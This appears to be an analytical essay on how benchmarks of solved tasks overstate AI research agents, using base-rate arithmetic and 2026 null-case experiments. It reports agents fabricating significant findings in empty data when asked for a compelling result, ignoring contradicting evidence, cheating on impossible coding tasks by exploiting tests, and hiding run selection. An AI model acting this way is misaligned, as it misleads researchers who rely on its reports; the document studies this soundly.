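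The reply is only partly convincing. A success that survives checking shows that at least one way of doing something works, while a failure shows only that one attempt didn't. DeepSeek's small models show how misleading a failure can be. To deal with this problem, Lee sorts failures into flawed methods, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. Lee considers the sound experiments almost always informative, but thinks a flawed method is worth reporting only if others are likely to repeat the mistake. Failures can also be useful in bulk. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who improved a language model's predictions of reaction outcomes by adding failed chemical reactions to its training data.

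Uncertainty about why research failed matters most when individual failures are used as benchmark tasks. If nobody knows whether the idea or the code was wrong, nobody can grade an agent's answer, so designers have good reason to prefer problems with a confirmed solution.

Even a failure that is useless as a task counts towards the base rate, the share of all directions tried that contain a result to be found. The base rate affects what a benchmark score means. Researchers lose time to badly executed projects as well as hopeless ones, and an agent doing open research would too. A developer could help a great deal by publishing how many directions it started in a year and how many it dropped, even without explaining why.

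## What a score on solvable tasks does not measure

The base rate matters because an agent can report a result in a direction that contains none. Let p be the base rate and s the detection rate, the share of directions containing a result in which the agent reports it. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of directions containing no result in which the agent reports one anyway. A share ps of all the directions an agent tries then leads to true reports, and a share (1 − p)f leads to false ones. The share of its reports that are true is

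ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this formula famous as an account of scientific research. Ioannidis credited earlier authors with the basic result, and *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces his model to the way doctors interpret diagnostic tests. In one of his examples, geneticists test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and only ten have one. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, they would find about 6 real links and 5,000 false ones. A variant that passes the test is twelve times as likely to have a real link as one picked at random, but the probability is still only 0.12%.

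Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect. They object that Ioannidis's model underweights studies as evidence, which makes his "proof" of the title's claim partly circular. They dispute the numbers he put into the formula, which is itself simple counting.

A benchmark of solved tasks has p = 1, so the term containing f drops out and the formula gives 100% however often the agent would report a result where there is none. The score estimates s, but estimating f requires null cases, and the benchmark has none. Failed runs might offer a clue if the scoring distinguished admitting failure from confidently giving a wrong answer, but CORE-Bench, for example, counts both as failures.

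### False results

Suppose agents A and B both have a detection rate of 70%, so both score 70% on a benchmark of solved tasks. A's false-positive rate is 5% and B's is 40%. Each tries 1,000 research directions, of which 100 contain a result.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 70% | 70% |
| True results reported, from 100 directions | 70 | 70 |
| False results reported, from 900 directions | 45 | 360 |
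| Share of reports that are true | 61% | 16% |

The difference shrinks as the base rate rises. If half of the directions contained a result, 93% of A's reports and 64% of B's would be true. At a base rate of 90%, the figures would be 99% and 94%, and it would hardly matter that the benchmark does not measure f.

A higher benchmark score would do little to make B's reports more reliable. Even if B detected every real result and scored 100%, only 22% of its reports would be true at the original base rate of 10%. As Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain in *Phantom Evidence*, the strength of a report as evidence is the ratio s/f. That ratio is 14 for A and 1.75 for B. Once s is fairly high, it can't rise much, so most further gains have to come from lowering f. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring how often a system produces convincing output when there is nothing to find.

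Some faults can raise the benchmark score. Ioannidis's model includes a term for bias, meaning anything in the design, analysis or reporting of a study that turns a negative result into a reported finding. Suppose A starts reporting a tenth of its negative results as findings. Some of these are real effects that it had missed, so its detection rate rises from 70% to 73%. Its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the share of its reported findings that are true falls from 61% to 36%. The three-point gain would appear only on tasks where the answer is whether an effect exists. On tasks that require a specific number, a finding produced this way would probably be wrong.

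### Stopping late

An agent that never reports anything false can still waste time on directions that contain nothing. Suppose a success costs c₁ days and a failure costs c₂ days. An agent succeeds in a share ps of its directions, so the average cost of each result is

c₁ + c₂(1 − ps)/(ps).

Suppose two agents both have a detection rate of 70% and spend 3 days on each success. One recognizes early when a direction won't work and spends 3 days on each failure, while the other spends 10. On solved tasks, each success takes the first agent 4.3 days on average and the second 7.3, including time spent on failures. If only 10% of tasks are solvable, each success takes them 43 and 136 days. A benchmark that reports only the success rate would show none of this difference, though one that records time would show some of it.

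The example assumes that the extra days on each failure gain nothing, which may understate the value of persistence. Suppose instead that those days let the second agent find every result that exists. On solved tasks it now looks better in every way, scoring 100% and taking 3 days per result. At a base rate of 10%, it still takes 93 days per result, more than twice as many as the agent that stops early. In this example, persistence takes fewer days per result only if more than about 82% of directions contain a result.

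These figures are invented, but Adamczewski and Bloom report a real cost from their test on unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 under a limit of $300 per problem, so they estimated an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. With the same spending per attempt and a 70% success rate, a solution would cost about $430. Most of the money went to failed attempts, and a benchmark on which most attempts succeed gives little idea of that expense.

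### Why solved problems overstate the detection rate

The benchmark score is also likely to overestimate s, because the problems people have solved are easier on average than all the problems they have tried. Suppose 100 directions each contain a result, and 60 of the results are easy to find and 40 are hard. Human researchers find 90% of the easy results and 20% of the hard ones. A benchmark designer then draws tasks from 62 solved problems, of which 54 are easy and 8 are hard.

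Now suppose an agent can find 85% of the easy results and 15% of the hard ones. It scores 76% on the benchmark, but its detection rate over all 100 directions is 57%. The agent would also miss most of the 38 results that people missed.

The argument that these benchmarks overstate an agent's ability depends on agents and people finding the same problems hard. If an agent did equally well on problems people have solved and problems they have failed to solve, the score would be accurate. If it did better on the unsolved ones, the score would be too low. This could happen because agents have some advantages, such as having read far more papers than any person. The overlap in difficulty is probably large, but nobody can measure it using solved problems alone.

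Testing on open problems may not give a fair estimate either, since designers select those too. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Tsoukalas and colleagues had asked Google's Gemini to choose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, partly for being good candidates for automated proof. Adamczewski and Bloom instead chose problems for their interest and difficulty. A success rate on the 500 conjectures probably overstates how well an agent would do on an average open conjecture, and a rate on Adamczewski and Bloom's problems probably understates it.

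Some problems labelled open turn out to have published solutions, including the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 was credited with solving. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a screening of 700 conjectures labelled open in which eight of the 13 answers were already in the literature. It warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate.

### The same problem in medical tests

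A diagnostic test can look better in a study than in a clinic. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests proved worthless after promising early results. One reason was that the studies included too narrow a range of ill and healthy people. Another was that the people reading the test and the people making the diagnosis did not work independently.

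One of their two examples was a test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release into the blood. Early researchers found it in 35 of 36 patients with bowel cancer. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic and Prognostic Serum Biomarkers* later combined 42 studies and estimated that the test detects 46% of cases. The test looks even weaker for finding cancer early. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection* used blood taken before diagnosis. In samples from the year before diagnosis, the test detected 25% of cancers at the usual threshold. A lower threshold raised this to 57.5%, but 19% of people without cancer then tested positive.

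A benchmark built from published successes contains only problems already known to be solvable. An AI system that solves them again may still fail on the unsolved problems that matter most.

Research on diagnostic tests suggests how large the distortion can be. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, who found that studies comparing known patients with a separate healthy group overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive test in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people. A threefold overestimate on this scale is smaller than it sounds. A test that detects 70% of cases with a 20% false positive rate would appear to detect about 82% with a 14% rate.

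A later analysis of 487 studies, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), found the highest estimates of accuracy in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. The odds ratio was 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Choosing patients because a doctor had referred them for the test halved the odds ratio, so selection can also make a test look worse.

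Adjusting for the base rate corrects only part of the error. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 hospital patients with infections and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a detection rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have an infection, 78% of positive results would be correct at those rates. But in a study of the general population the rates are 72% and 8%, and only 50% of positive results would be correct. Similarly, putting a benchmark score into the formula with a realistic p would still give too favourable an answer if s is too high.

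The comparison makes research benchmarks look better than they are in one respect. The medical studies included some healthy people, so they produced an estimate of f, even if a poor one. A benchmark of solved tasks is more like a study that tests only people known to be ill, in which a test that always came back positive would score 100%. Research tasks are usually harder to pass than that, because the agent must find the right answer and not just report that there is one. But an agent that always claims to have found something doesn't score lower for it.

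### Checking, filtering and skill

False reports do little harm if they are easy to check. A program can check a formal proof, for example, so an agent that produces many bad proofs mainly wastes computing time. Fa and Culjak contrast software, where an agent can run its code against tests, with empirical science, where only new experiments can rule out most wrong explanations. Agents can also search for flaws in their own claims with very little effort, and Fa and Culjak want this to become standard. But searching existing data for flaws cannot replace new experiments.

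When people have to check the reports, the time they need depends heavily on f. Getting 70 true results means checking 115 reports from agent A or 430 from agent B. If each check takes an expert five days, each true result takes about 8 days for A and 31 for B.

Replication is another form of checking, and Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that it raises the share of findings that are true. If A had to find each result in two independent attempts before reporting it, 96% of its reports would be true. The same rule would raise B's share of true reports only from 16% to 25%, because B would make a false report both times in 16% of empty directions.

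Those figures depend on the attempts being independent, but two runs of the same agent may make the same mistake. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate that if repeated attempts have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives no more information than about ten independent attempts.

A related reply is that people read what agents report and discard the bad results. The evidence that they can do this isn't very encouraging, though it is mostly about ideas and papers. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists tended to favour ideas that resembled their own. Automated judges were a poor substitute, since none correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings.

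Bao and colleagues also compared reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When two reviewers had each scored the same pair of papers, they agreed about which was better 61% of the time. If one paper in each pair really was better and the reviewers' errors were independent, each reviewer would be right about 73% of the time. Sorting true reports from false ones with that accuracy would raise the share of B's reports that are true from 16% to 35%, but would discard about a quarter of the true ones. This is only a rough guide, because reviewers judge more than truth. Specialists who rerun the analysis would presumably do better, but they would be doing the work of checking.

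If f falls as s rises, a high benchmark score is indirect evidence of a low false-positive rate. This seems plausible for errors that come from incompetence, because an agent good enough to find real results should also be good at spotting bugs and flukes. But Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that improvement makes convincing output more reliable only if training rewards truth. When training rewards whatever passes a judge that sees only the output, the model can learn to satisfy the judge.

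A false-positive rate also depends on how much evidence an agent requires before it reports a finding, and an agent that requires less will have a higher s and a higher f. Bao and colleagues found that all the models they tested proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than scientists did, which could make agents slow to conclude that a direction is empty.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, had agents search simulated financial returns for a predictable pattern. Of three commercial agents, the one that detected the most real patterns also reported the most false ones. With Liu's rates and a base rate of 10%, the formula reverses their order. About 28% of reports from GPT-6.1 Sol, which detected the fewest patterns, would be true, compared with under 20% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. Three agents on one kind of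 task are too few to show how s and f move together in general. But a benchmark without null cases would have ranked these three in the wrong order for a user whose directions are mostly empty, and developers who trained agents to score well on it could make the problem worse.

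## How agents behave when there is nothing to find

To measure how often an agent reports a result that doesn't exist, researchers need null cases, which are test cases built so that there is nothing to find. In 2026 researchers built them by simulating data with no pattern, deleting the evidence from real datasets, and writing contradictions into mathematics problems. Agents usually gave a positive answer much more often than the evidence justified, but the rate depended heavily on the wording of the request.

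### Searching random data for a pattern

Liu's test with simulated financial returns is the cleanest of these experiments because Liu knew the correct answer for every series. Each of the 350 series contained 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors. In 240 series, one predictor had a weak real effect, explaining between 0.25% and 1% of the variation in returns. In the other 110, no predictor had any effect.

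The agent could write and run code in a closed environment, with a budget of 40 calls for running code and trying models. It had to build a forecasting model and say whether the model would beat a simple forecast, the average of all past returns. The instructions also let it answer that no model would beat the average, or stop and report that it had found no predictability. For comparison, Liu ran a standard regression test of nine possible predictors on the same data, requiring stronger evidence because the test tried nine of them.

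| | Success reported in the 110 null series | Success reported in the 80 series with the strongest signal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% |

Opus 5.5 and Terra found more of the real signals than the test did, but they also accepted weaker evidence. Liu loosened the test until it made as many false reports as each agent. The loosened test then detected an estimated 3 to 10 percentage points more signals than the three commercial agents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3-32B, an older open model, was 42 points behind the loosened test.

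The agents' typical false-positive rates may be a little lower than the table suggests, because the null series were by chance slightly harder than usual. In 41 of the 80 series Liu used for this comparison (51%), at least one useless variable looked significant on its own, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation.

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if the evidence would meet the usual 5% significance standard after accounting for every model they had tried. False reports almost disappeared, but so did many of the true ones. The last two columns below show the share of reports that would be true at a base rate of 10%, calculated from these rates. Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule as a control, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

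| | False-positive rate, without → with the rule | Detection rate, without → with the rule | True reports without the rule | True reports with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% | 20% | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% | 25% | No false reports in 110 series |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% | 16% | 63% |

Suppose Opus 5.5 tried 1,000 directions, of which 100 contained a signal. Without the rule, it would make 74 true reports and 306 false ones; with the rule, it would make 45 true and 27 false. Someone who has to check every report would probably prefer the rule, even though it misses 29 more real signals.

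These shares somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because Liu counted a detection whenever an agent reported success on a series with a real predictor, even if the agent had picked the wrong variable. The figures are also imprecise. Opus 5.5 made only three false reports under the rule, so its underlying false-report rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%, which would make the share of true reports anywhere from 83% to 38%.

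Sol and Terra overreacted to the rule, which set a 5% standard. Sol made false reports in 0% of the null series and detected 6% of the real signals, while Terra made false reports in 1% and detected 15%. Liu estimates that a regression test with a 1% false-positive rate would have detected about 25% of the signals. Adding this single sentence moved both agents from settling too early on positive results to settling too early on negative ones.

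Running the same agent again would not remove many of the false reports. Liu ran each agent three times on 20 of the null series, and Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict all three times on 80% of them. If each run had erred independently 34% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about a third of the series. Each run uses the same data, so an accidental pattern that causes a false report in one run will often cause one in the others.

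### What the agent expects to find

Liu's other experiment is the most directly relevant to known-answer bias. The agents analysed the same 160 series, some with a real signal and some without, under three versions of the instructions. The neutral version did not mention earlier work. The optimistic version added a sentence saying that prior research indicated a real signal, and the sceptical version added that forecasting of this kind was very unlikely to work.

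| Share of series in which the agent reported success | Sceptical | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Many of the series contained a real signal, so these aren't false-positive rates. But the optimistic sentence also increased the number of reported successes in series with no signal. The simulation was flawed because it reused the same random shocks, and some of the models, mainly Terra's, learned to exploit the repeats. When Liu recounted every such case in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical results fell from 53 to 42 percentage points.

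An agent can reasonably take account of earlier research, as a careful statistician would. The concern is how much the agents' conclusions depended on a claim that gave no details and that they couldn't check. In a benchmark of solved tasks, the optimistic claim is implicit in every task and always true, so the benchmark rewards agents that accept it on little evidence.

Reading the literature may have a similar effect. Journals publish few negative results, so an agent that begins by looking up earlier work will usually read about positive ones. Liu did not test this, but the optimistic sentence is a short version of what the agent would read.

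Rates are even higher when researchers ask agents for a finding. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The simulated data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months, and the programme had no effect on any of them. They asked an agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result for 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol for 88%, and GPT-6-Luna for 97 of 99.

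Opus 5.5 and Sol ranked in the opposite order in Liu's experiment, where Sol made about half as many false reports as Opus 5.5. A model's false-positive rate therefore depends on the task and its wording, so a developer could not measure it once and print it beside the model's benchmark score.

Nine outcomes measured twice give 18 obvious comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would look significant by chance in about 60% of datasets. Luna reached 98%, so it must have gone further, for example by trying different subgroups and adjustments. Its prompt invited it to explore the data and asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was, so an attentive reader would have had some warning. But a reviewer who only checked the code might have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in how the agents chose which analysis to report. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents'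 programs on new data with no effect, the programs found a significant result about 5% of the time, as a valid test should.

Agents might be unusually prone to report false effects in simulated data, so the researchers repeated the test with data from three published economics experiments. They shuffled the treatment labels among participants or, in one case, added an imaginary treatment. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

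They also tried a correction applied from outside the agent, which reruns it on many subsets of the data and measures how much more often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks significant. The stronger this tendency, the stricter the significance threshold for the original result. This reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to between 2% and 5%, depending on the number of reruns. When the programme had a moderate effect, Luna reported something significant in every dataset, and half of those reports survived the correction. Without the correction, a significant report from Luna carried almost no information, since Luna produced one 98% of the time when there was no effect and 100% of the time when there was one.

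Agents seem to behave better when asked a narrower question. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave GPT-5.2-Codex eleven real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran the agent 100 times on each dataset and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled to destroy any relationship. On five datasets, the agent's average answer was a clear yes on the real data but not on the shuffled copy. On five others, its average answer on the real data was a no, and for two of these its answers on the real and shuffled data were nearly the same. Only one dataset produced an average yes that was hard to distinguish from the agent's answers on the shuffled copy.

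This agent could answer no when somebody had already chosen the question. These results are averages over 100 runs, however, and Rewolinski and colleagues warn that a single run could still support a yes answer that the full set did not. The agent also had far less freedom than Luna, who could choose among outcomes, subgroups and methods until something worked.

### Answers that outlast their evidence

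Known answers can also hide whether an agent used the evidence at all. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 biology questions from a benchmark for AI scientists. Each question comes with a list of possible answers and a dataset showing how active each gene is in individual cells. In one altered copy of the data, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the gene in question. In another, they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. In a third, they changed only irrelevant details, such as the order of the cells, and the agents' answers were as stable as when the test was rerun on unaltered data.

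Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the credit. Agents said that the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of these runs, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. One agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. It noticed that the gene was missing from the data, then chose that gene because it was "the only option left".

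When the evidence pointed to a different answer, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also responded to both changes, accuracy fell from 95% to 41%.

Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so the agents don't appear to have rejected the data for contradicting well-established facts, as a biologist reasonably might. Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, so that the agents could not rely on memory. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. The agents could analyse the data well enough, but their prior knowledge seems to have overridden the analysis.

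The question format encouraged this. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, Claude agents earned less than half as much credit for the original answer after the evidence was removed, and they did no worse on intact data. The option didn't help when the evidence was reversed, where the data did support an answer. The language models that graded the runs added to the problem because they graded against the benchmark's original answers. A run that followed the reversed evidence outscored one that ignored it only about 12% of the time.

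An open question has no published answer for the agent to remember, so this exact failure can't occur. But an agent usually expects an experiment to turn out a certain way, and these results suggest that it may report the expected result even when its own data contradict it. A benchmark can't detect this if its answers match what the agent already believes.

### Problems that have no solution

Unsolvable mathematics problems can test whether a model recognises that no answer exists. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing essential information or adding a contradiction. One variant asks how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, but also requires the two letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step and answered 1,170.

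The researchers tested seven open models with between 4 and 31 billion parameters. About 81% of the problems were unsolvable, but the models called only 23% to 46% of all the problems unsolvable. Even the most cautious model must therefore have tried to solve at least four in ten of the unsolvable ones. These figures are a generous estimate of the models' caution, because some prompts warned that a problem might have no solution.

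The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. The classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.87, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This activity therefore carried some information about solvability, but it's less clear that the information affected the models' answers. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the two Qwen models they altered answered more often that a problem was unsolvable, but the Llama and Gemma models' answers did not change.

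When warned, the models identified more of the unsolvable problems and still rarely rejected a solvable one. Liu's rule led to many more wrong rejections, probably because the tasks differ. A careful reader can find the flaw in the text of an altered problem, but in Liu's data a weak signal can look exactly like a coincidence, so an agent that demands more evidence will inevitably reject some real signals.

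A coding agent given an impossible task can also cheat. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives coding agents tasks that cannot be completed honestly. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents in this situation exploit the test cases meant to check their work. An ordinary coding benchmark would count the same behaviour as a success, and because its tasks do have solutions, there would be no obvious reason to suspect cheating.

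### Rejecting ideas before testing them

Researchers also have to reject most ideas before they run any experiment, and language models seem reluctant to do this. Bao and colleagues had scientists and three language models rate the same AI-generated hypotheses on a nine-point scale. The models' scores clustered in the upper middle, with few of the very low or very high scores that scientists routinely gave. Encouraging the models to use the extremes increased the spread of their scores by only 0.33 points.

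The models did better when asked to choose between two hypotheses, agreeing with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question. Models can learn some of this skill, since one that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with biologists on 62% to 69% of pairs, depending on the quality they were judging.

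Models also show this reluctance by proposing hypotheses of "no effect" less often than scientists do. This held for all 26 models that Bao and colleagues tested, including two that could search the web. The researchers attribute it to training on a literature that rarely reports failures. In 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences, they also found that the share of abstracts with no negative claim had been falling for years but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing suggests that language models may have contributed, though other things also changed in those years.

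### What these tests show about machine learning research

The evidence closest to machine learning research comes from agents' logs of real experiments. Nobody built null cases into these experiments, but the logs show which gains were real. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined eight runs in which agents tried to beat the record for training a small language model quickly. Of the experiments that the agents described as improvements, only 16% had beaten the best earlier result in the same run. That figure directly measures what the formula calculates.

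The agents' judgements were somewhat informative, since only 1% of the experiments they called failures had beaten the earlier best. But repeating a training run with identical settings changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so they often mistook chance improvements for real ones. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a gain that wasn't real.

Shi and colleagues found less encouraging results in a chip design benchmark, where 29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real. The rate was about the same, 31%, for experiments on which the agents gave no verdict. InnovationEval, which *Beyond fabrication* also describes, gave similar results for model training. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. After the evaluators removed the effect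 of this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

These results make it likely that agents accept chance gains in machine learning research, as they do in simulated data, but Liu's rates may not apply there. An agent that trains models can repeat a run with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, whereas Liu's agents couldn't ask for more months of returns. Enough repeats would expose most chance gains, but agents often don't run them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, reports that many studies by agents use a single seed and give no estimate of how much results vary.

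A true null case also requires somebody to know that there is nothing to find. Liu could guarantee this because a program had generated the returns. Nobody can guarantee it for a new training method, which may fail in one attempt and work in the next, as DeepSeek's did when its developers moved to larger models. Altered mathematics problems resemble research even less, because a research dead end seldom contains a contradiction that the agent could find by reading the question.

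The tests also provide little evidence about persistence. Liu's agents had 40 calls and faced no penalty for stopping early. In research, an agent may have to decide after a week of failures whether to spend another week.

Results like these can go out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that when researchers find a weakness in one model, they can't assume that later models will share it. For example, in an earlier experiment, agents told to adopt a political view on immigration tended to find statistical results that supported it. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Luna also reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 empty datasets, so resistance to one kind of pressure did not bring resistance to another. The tests of unsolvable problems and research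 ideas used older or smaller models than these, so their exact rates probably no longer describe the strongest systems.

Researchers could build better null cases for machine learning. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest shuffling a dataset's labels, removing the part of a model that is supposed to produce the effect, or giving the system a sham target. They stress that the null case has to go through the whole procedure, including the choice of which result to report. This matters because each program that agents wrote for Gunsilius and colleagues would have passed a check that started after that choice. For an agent that does machine learning research, the simplest null case might be a change to the training code that has no effect. The evaluator would let the agent run as many experiments as it chose and record how often it reported an improvement.

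Some standard measurements also need to be tested where there is nothing to find. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined a statistic that researchers use to measure how much a model gains from training on its own output. The statistic should have been zero for an untrained model, but it was 0.280, and the obvious correction lowered it only to 0.058. A researcher who compares a new method's score with zero instead of an untrained model's score will see progress even when there is none.

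## Tests on research questions without a published answer

Questions at the edge of a field have no known correct answers to grade against, and researchers cannot build guaranteed null cases from them. Researchers can instead send AI-written papers to a conference and see whether the reviewers accept them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that acceptance proves much. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second review would reject about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, so the failures go unreported, as in Rosenthal's file drawer problem.

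Researchers tried two other ways of grading in 2026. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions that other people had answered but not yet published, and asked those people to review the results. For Into the Unknown, Lee and colleagues had scientists write down in advance the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Agents did badly on both tests. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote no paper that met the scientists' conditions, yet it beat an expert's solution on 86% of the problems in REE, a November 2026 benchmark whose problems have known answers. The scientists' questions have no known answers, but the two benchmarks differ in several other ways that could explain much of the gap.

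### Questions from two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training. The graders have spent months on the question, so they can judge the work in detail.

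Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they started with, so the agent had to design a detector that warns when this happens.

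The authors already had private results, so these were known-answer tasks. They wrote the questions without pointing to a promising method, but their wording still revealed some of what they knew. In the TabPFN question, they list four properties of the model that a detector could exploit and warn that a detector that doesn't use them is "leaving signal on the table". An agent that reads this has good reason to believe that a solution exists.

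Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions under OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 in credit for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions, and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable draft.

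The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the fault and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

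The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 (strong reject). David Africa, who co-wrote the original Personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow. The collaborators had estimated a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The reviewers did think the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The Personas agent also produced a small finding about a known problem, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have that effect.

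The TabPFN agent's best result was a detector that used only the model's predictions. It beat two published detectors on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 on that data to 0.60 on real data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The task was to find a method that depended on the special properties of these models, so even a stronger version of this detector would not have answered the research question.

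### Rejecting good ideas on weak evidence

The agents went wrong mainly after their first experiments. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it tested only one, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but it never resumed its search for a method and wrote a paper arguing that no detector could gain anything from the model's internal workings.

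Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original TabPFN paper, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy. A few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail, particularly when the tests are weak. The agents mostly used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, on which a good idea could easily look useless.

Suppose a researcher has six independent ideas, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 47%. The researcher tests each idea with an experiment that detects a working idea only 30% of the time and wrongly favours a useless one 5% of the time. If all six tests fail, the chance that at least one idea works is still 38%. If the experiments could detect a working idea 90% of the time, and the TabPFN agent wrote as if its own could, six failures would reduce that chance to 7%.

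The order of the tests made things worse. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents always began with their most ambitious idea, so weak experiments eliminated the best ideas first. Africa noticed that the agent replaced each idea it dropped with a duller, more limited one.

The agents that reached these premature negative results drew a firm conclusion from weak evidence, as did the other agents that reported false positives in data with nothing to find. The task may have influenced which conclusion they drew. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding, and an agent could produce one by trying more analyses. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to submit a paper, and their AI reviewers criticised unsupported claims, so a heavily qualified negative result was probably the easiest paper to defend.

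Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design gave the agents no option to abstain, and that this may have pushed one of them towards a negative paper. An option to abstain might have improved that agent's report, but the lack of one would not explain why the agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours.

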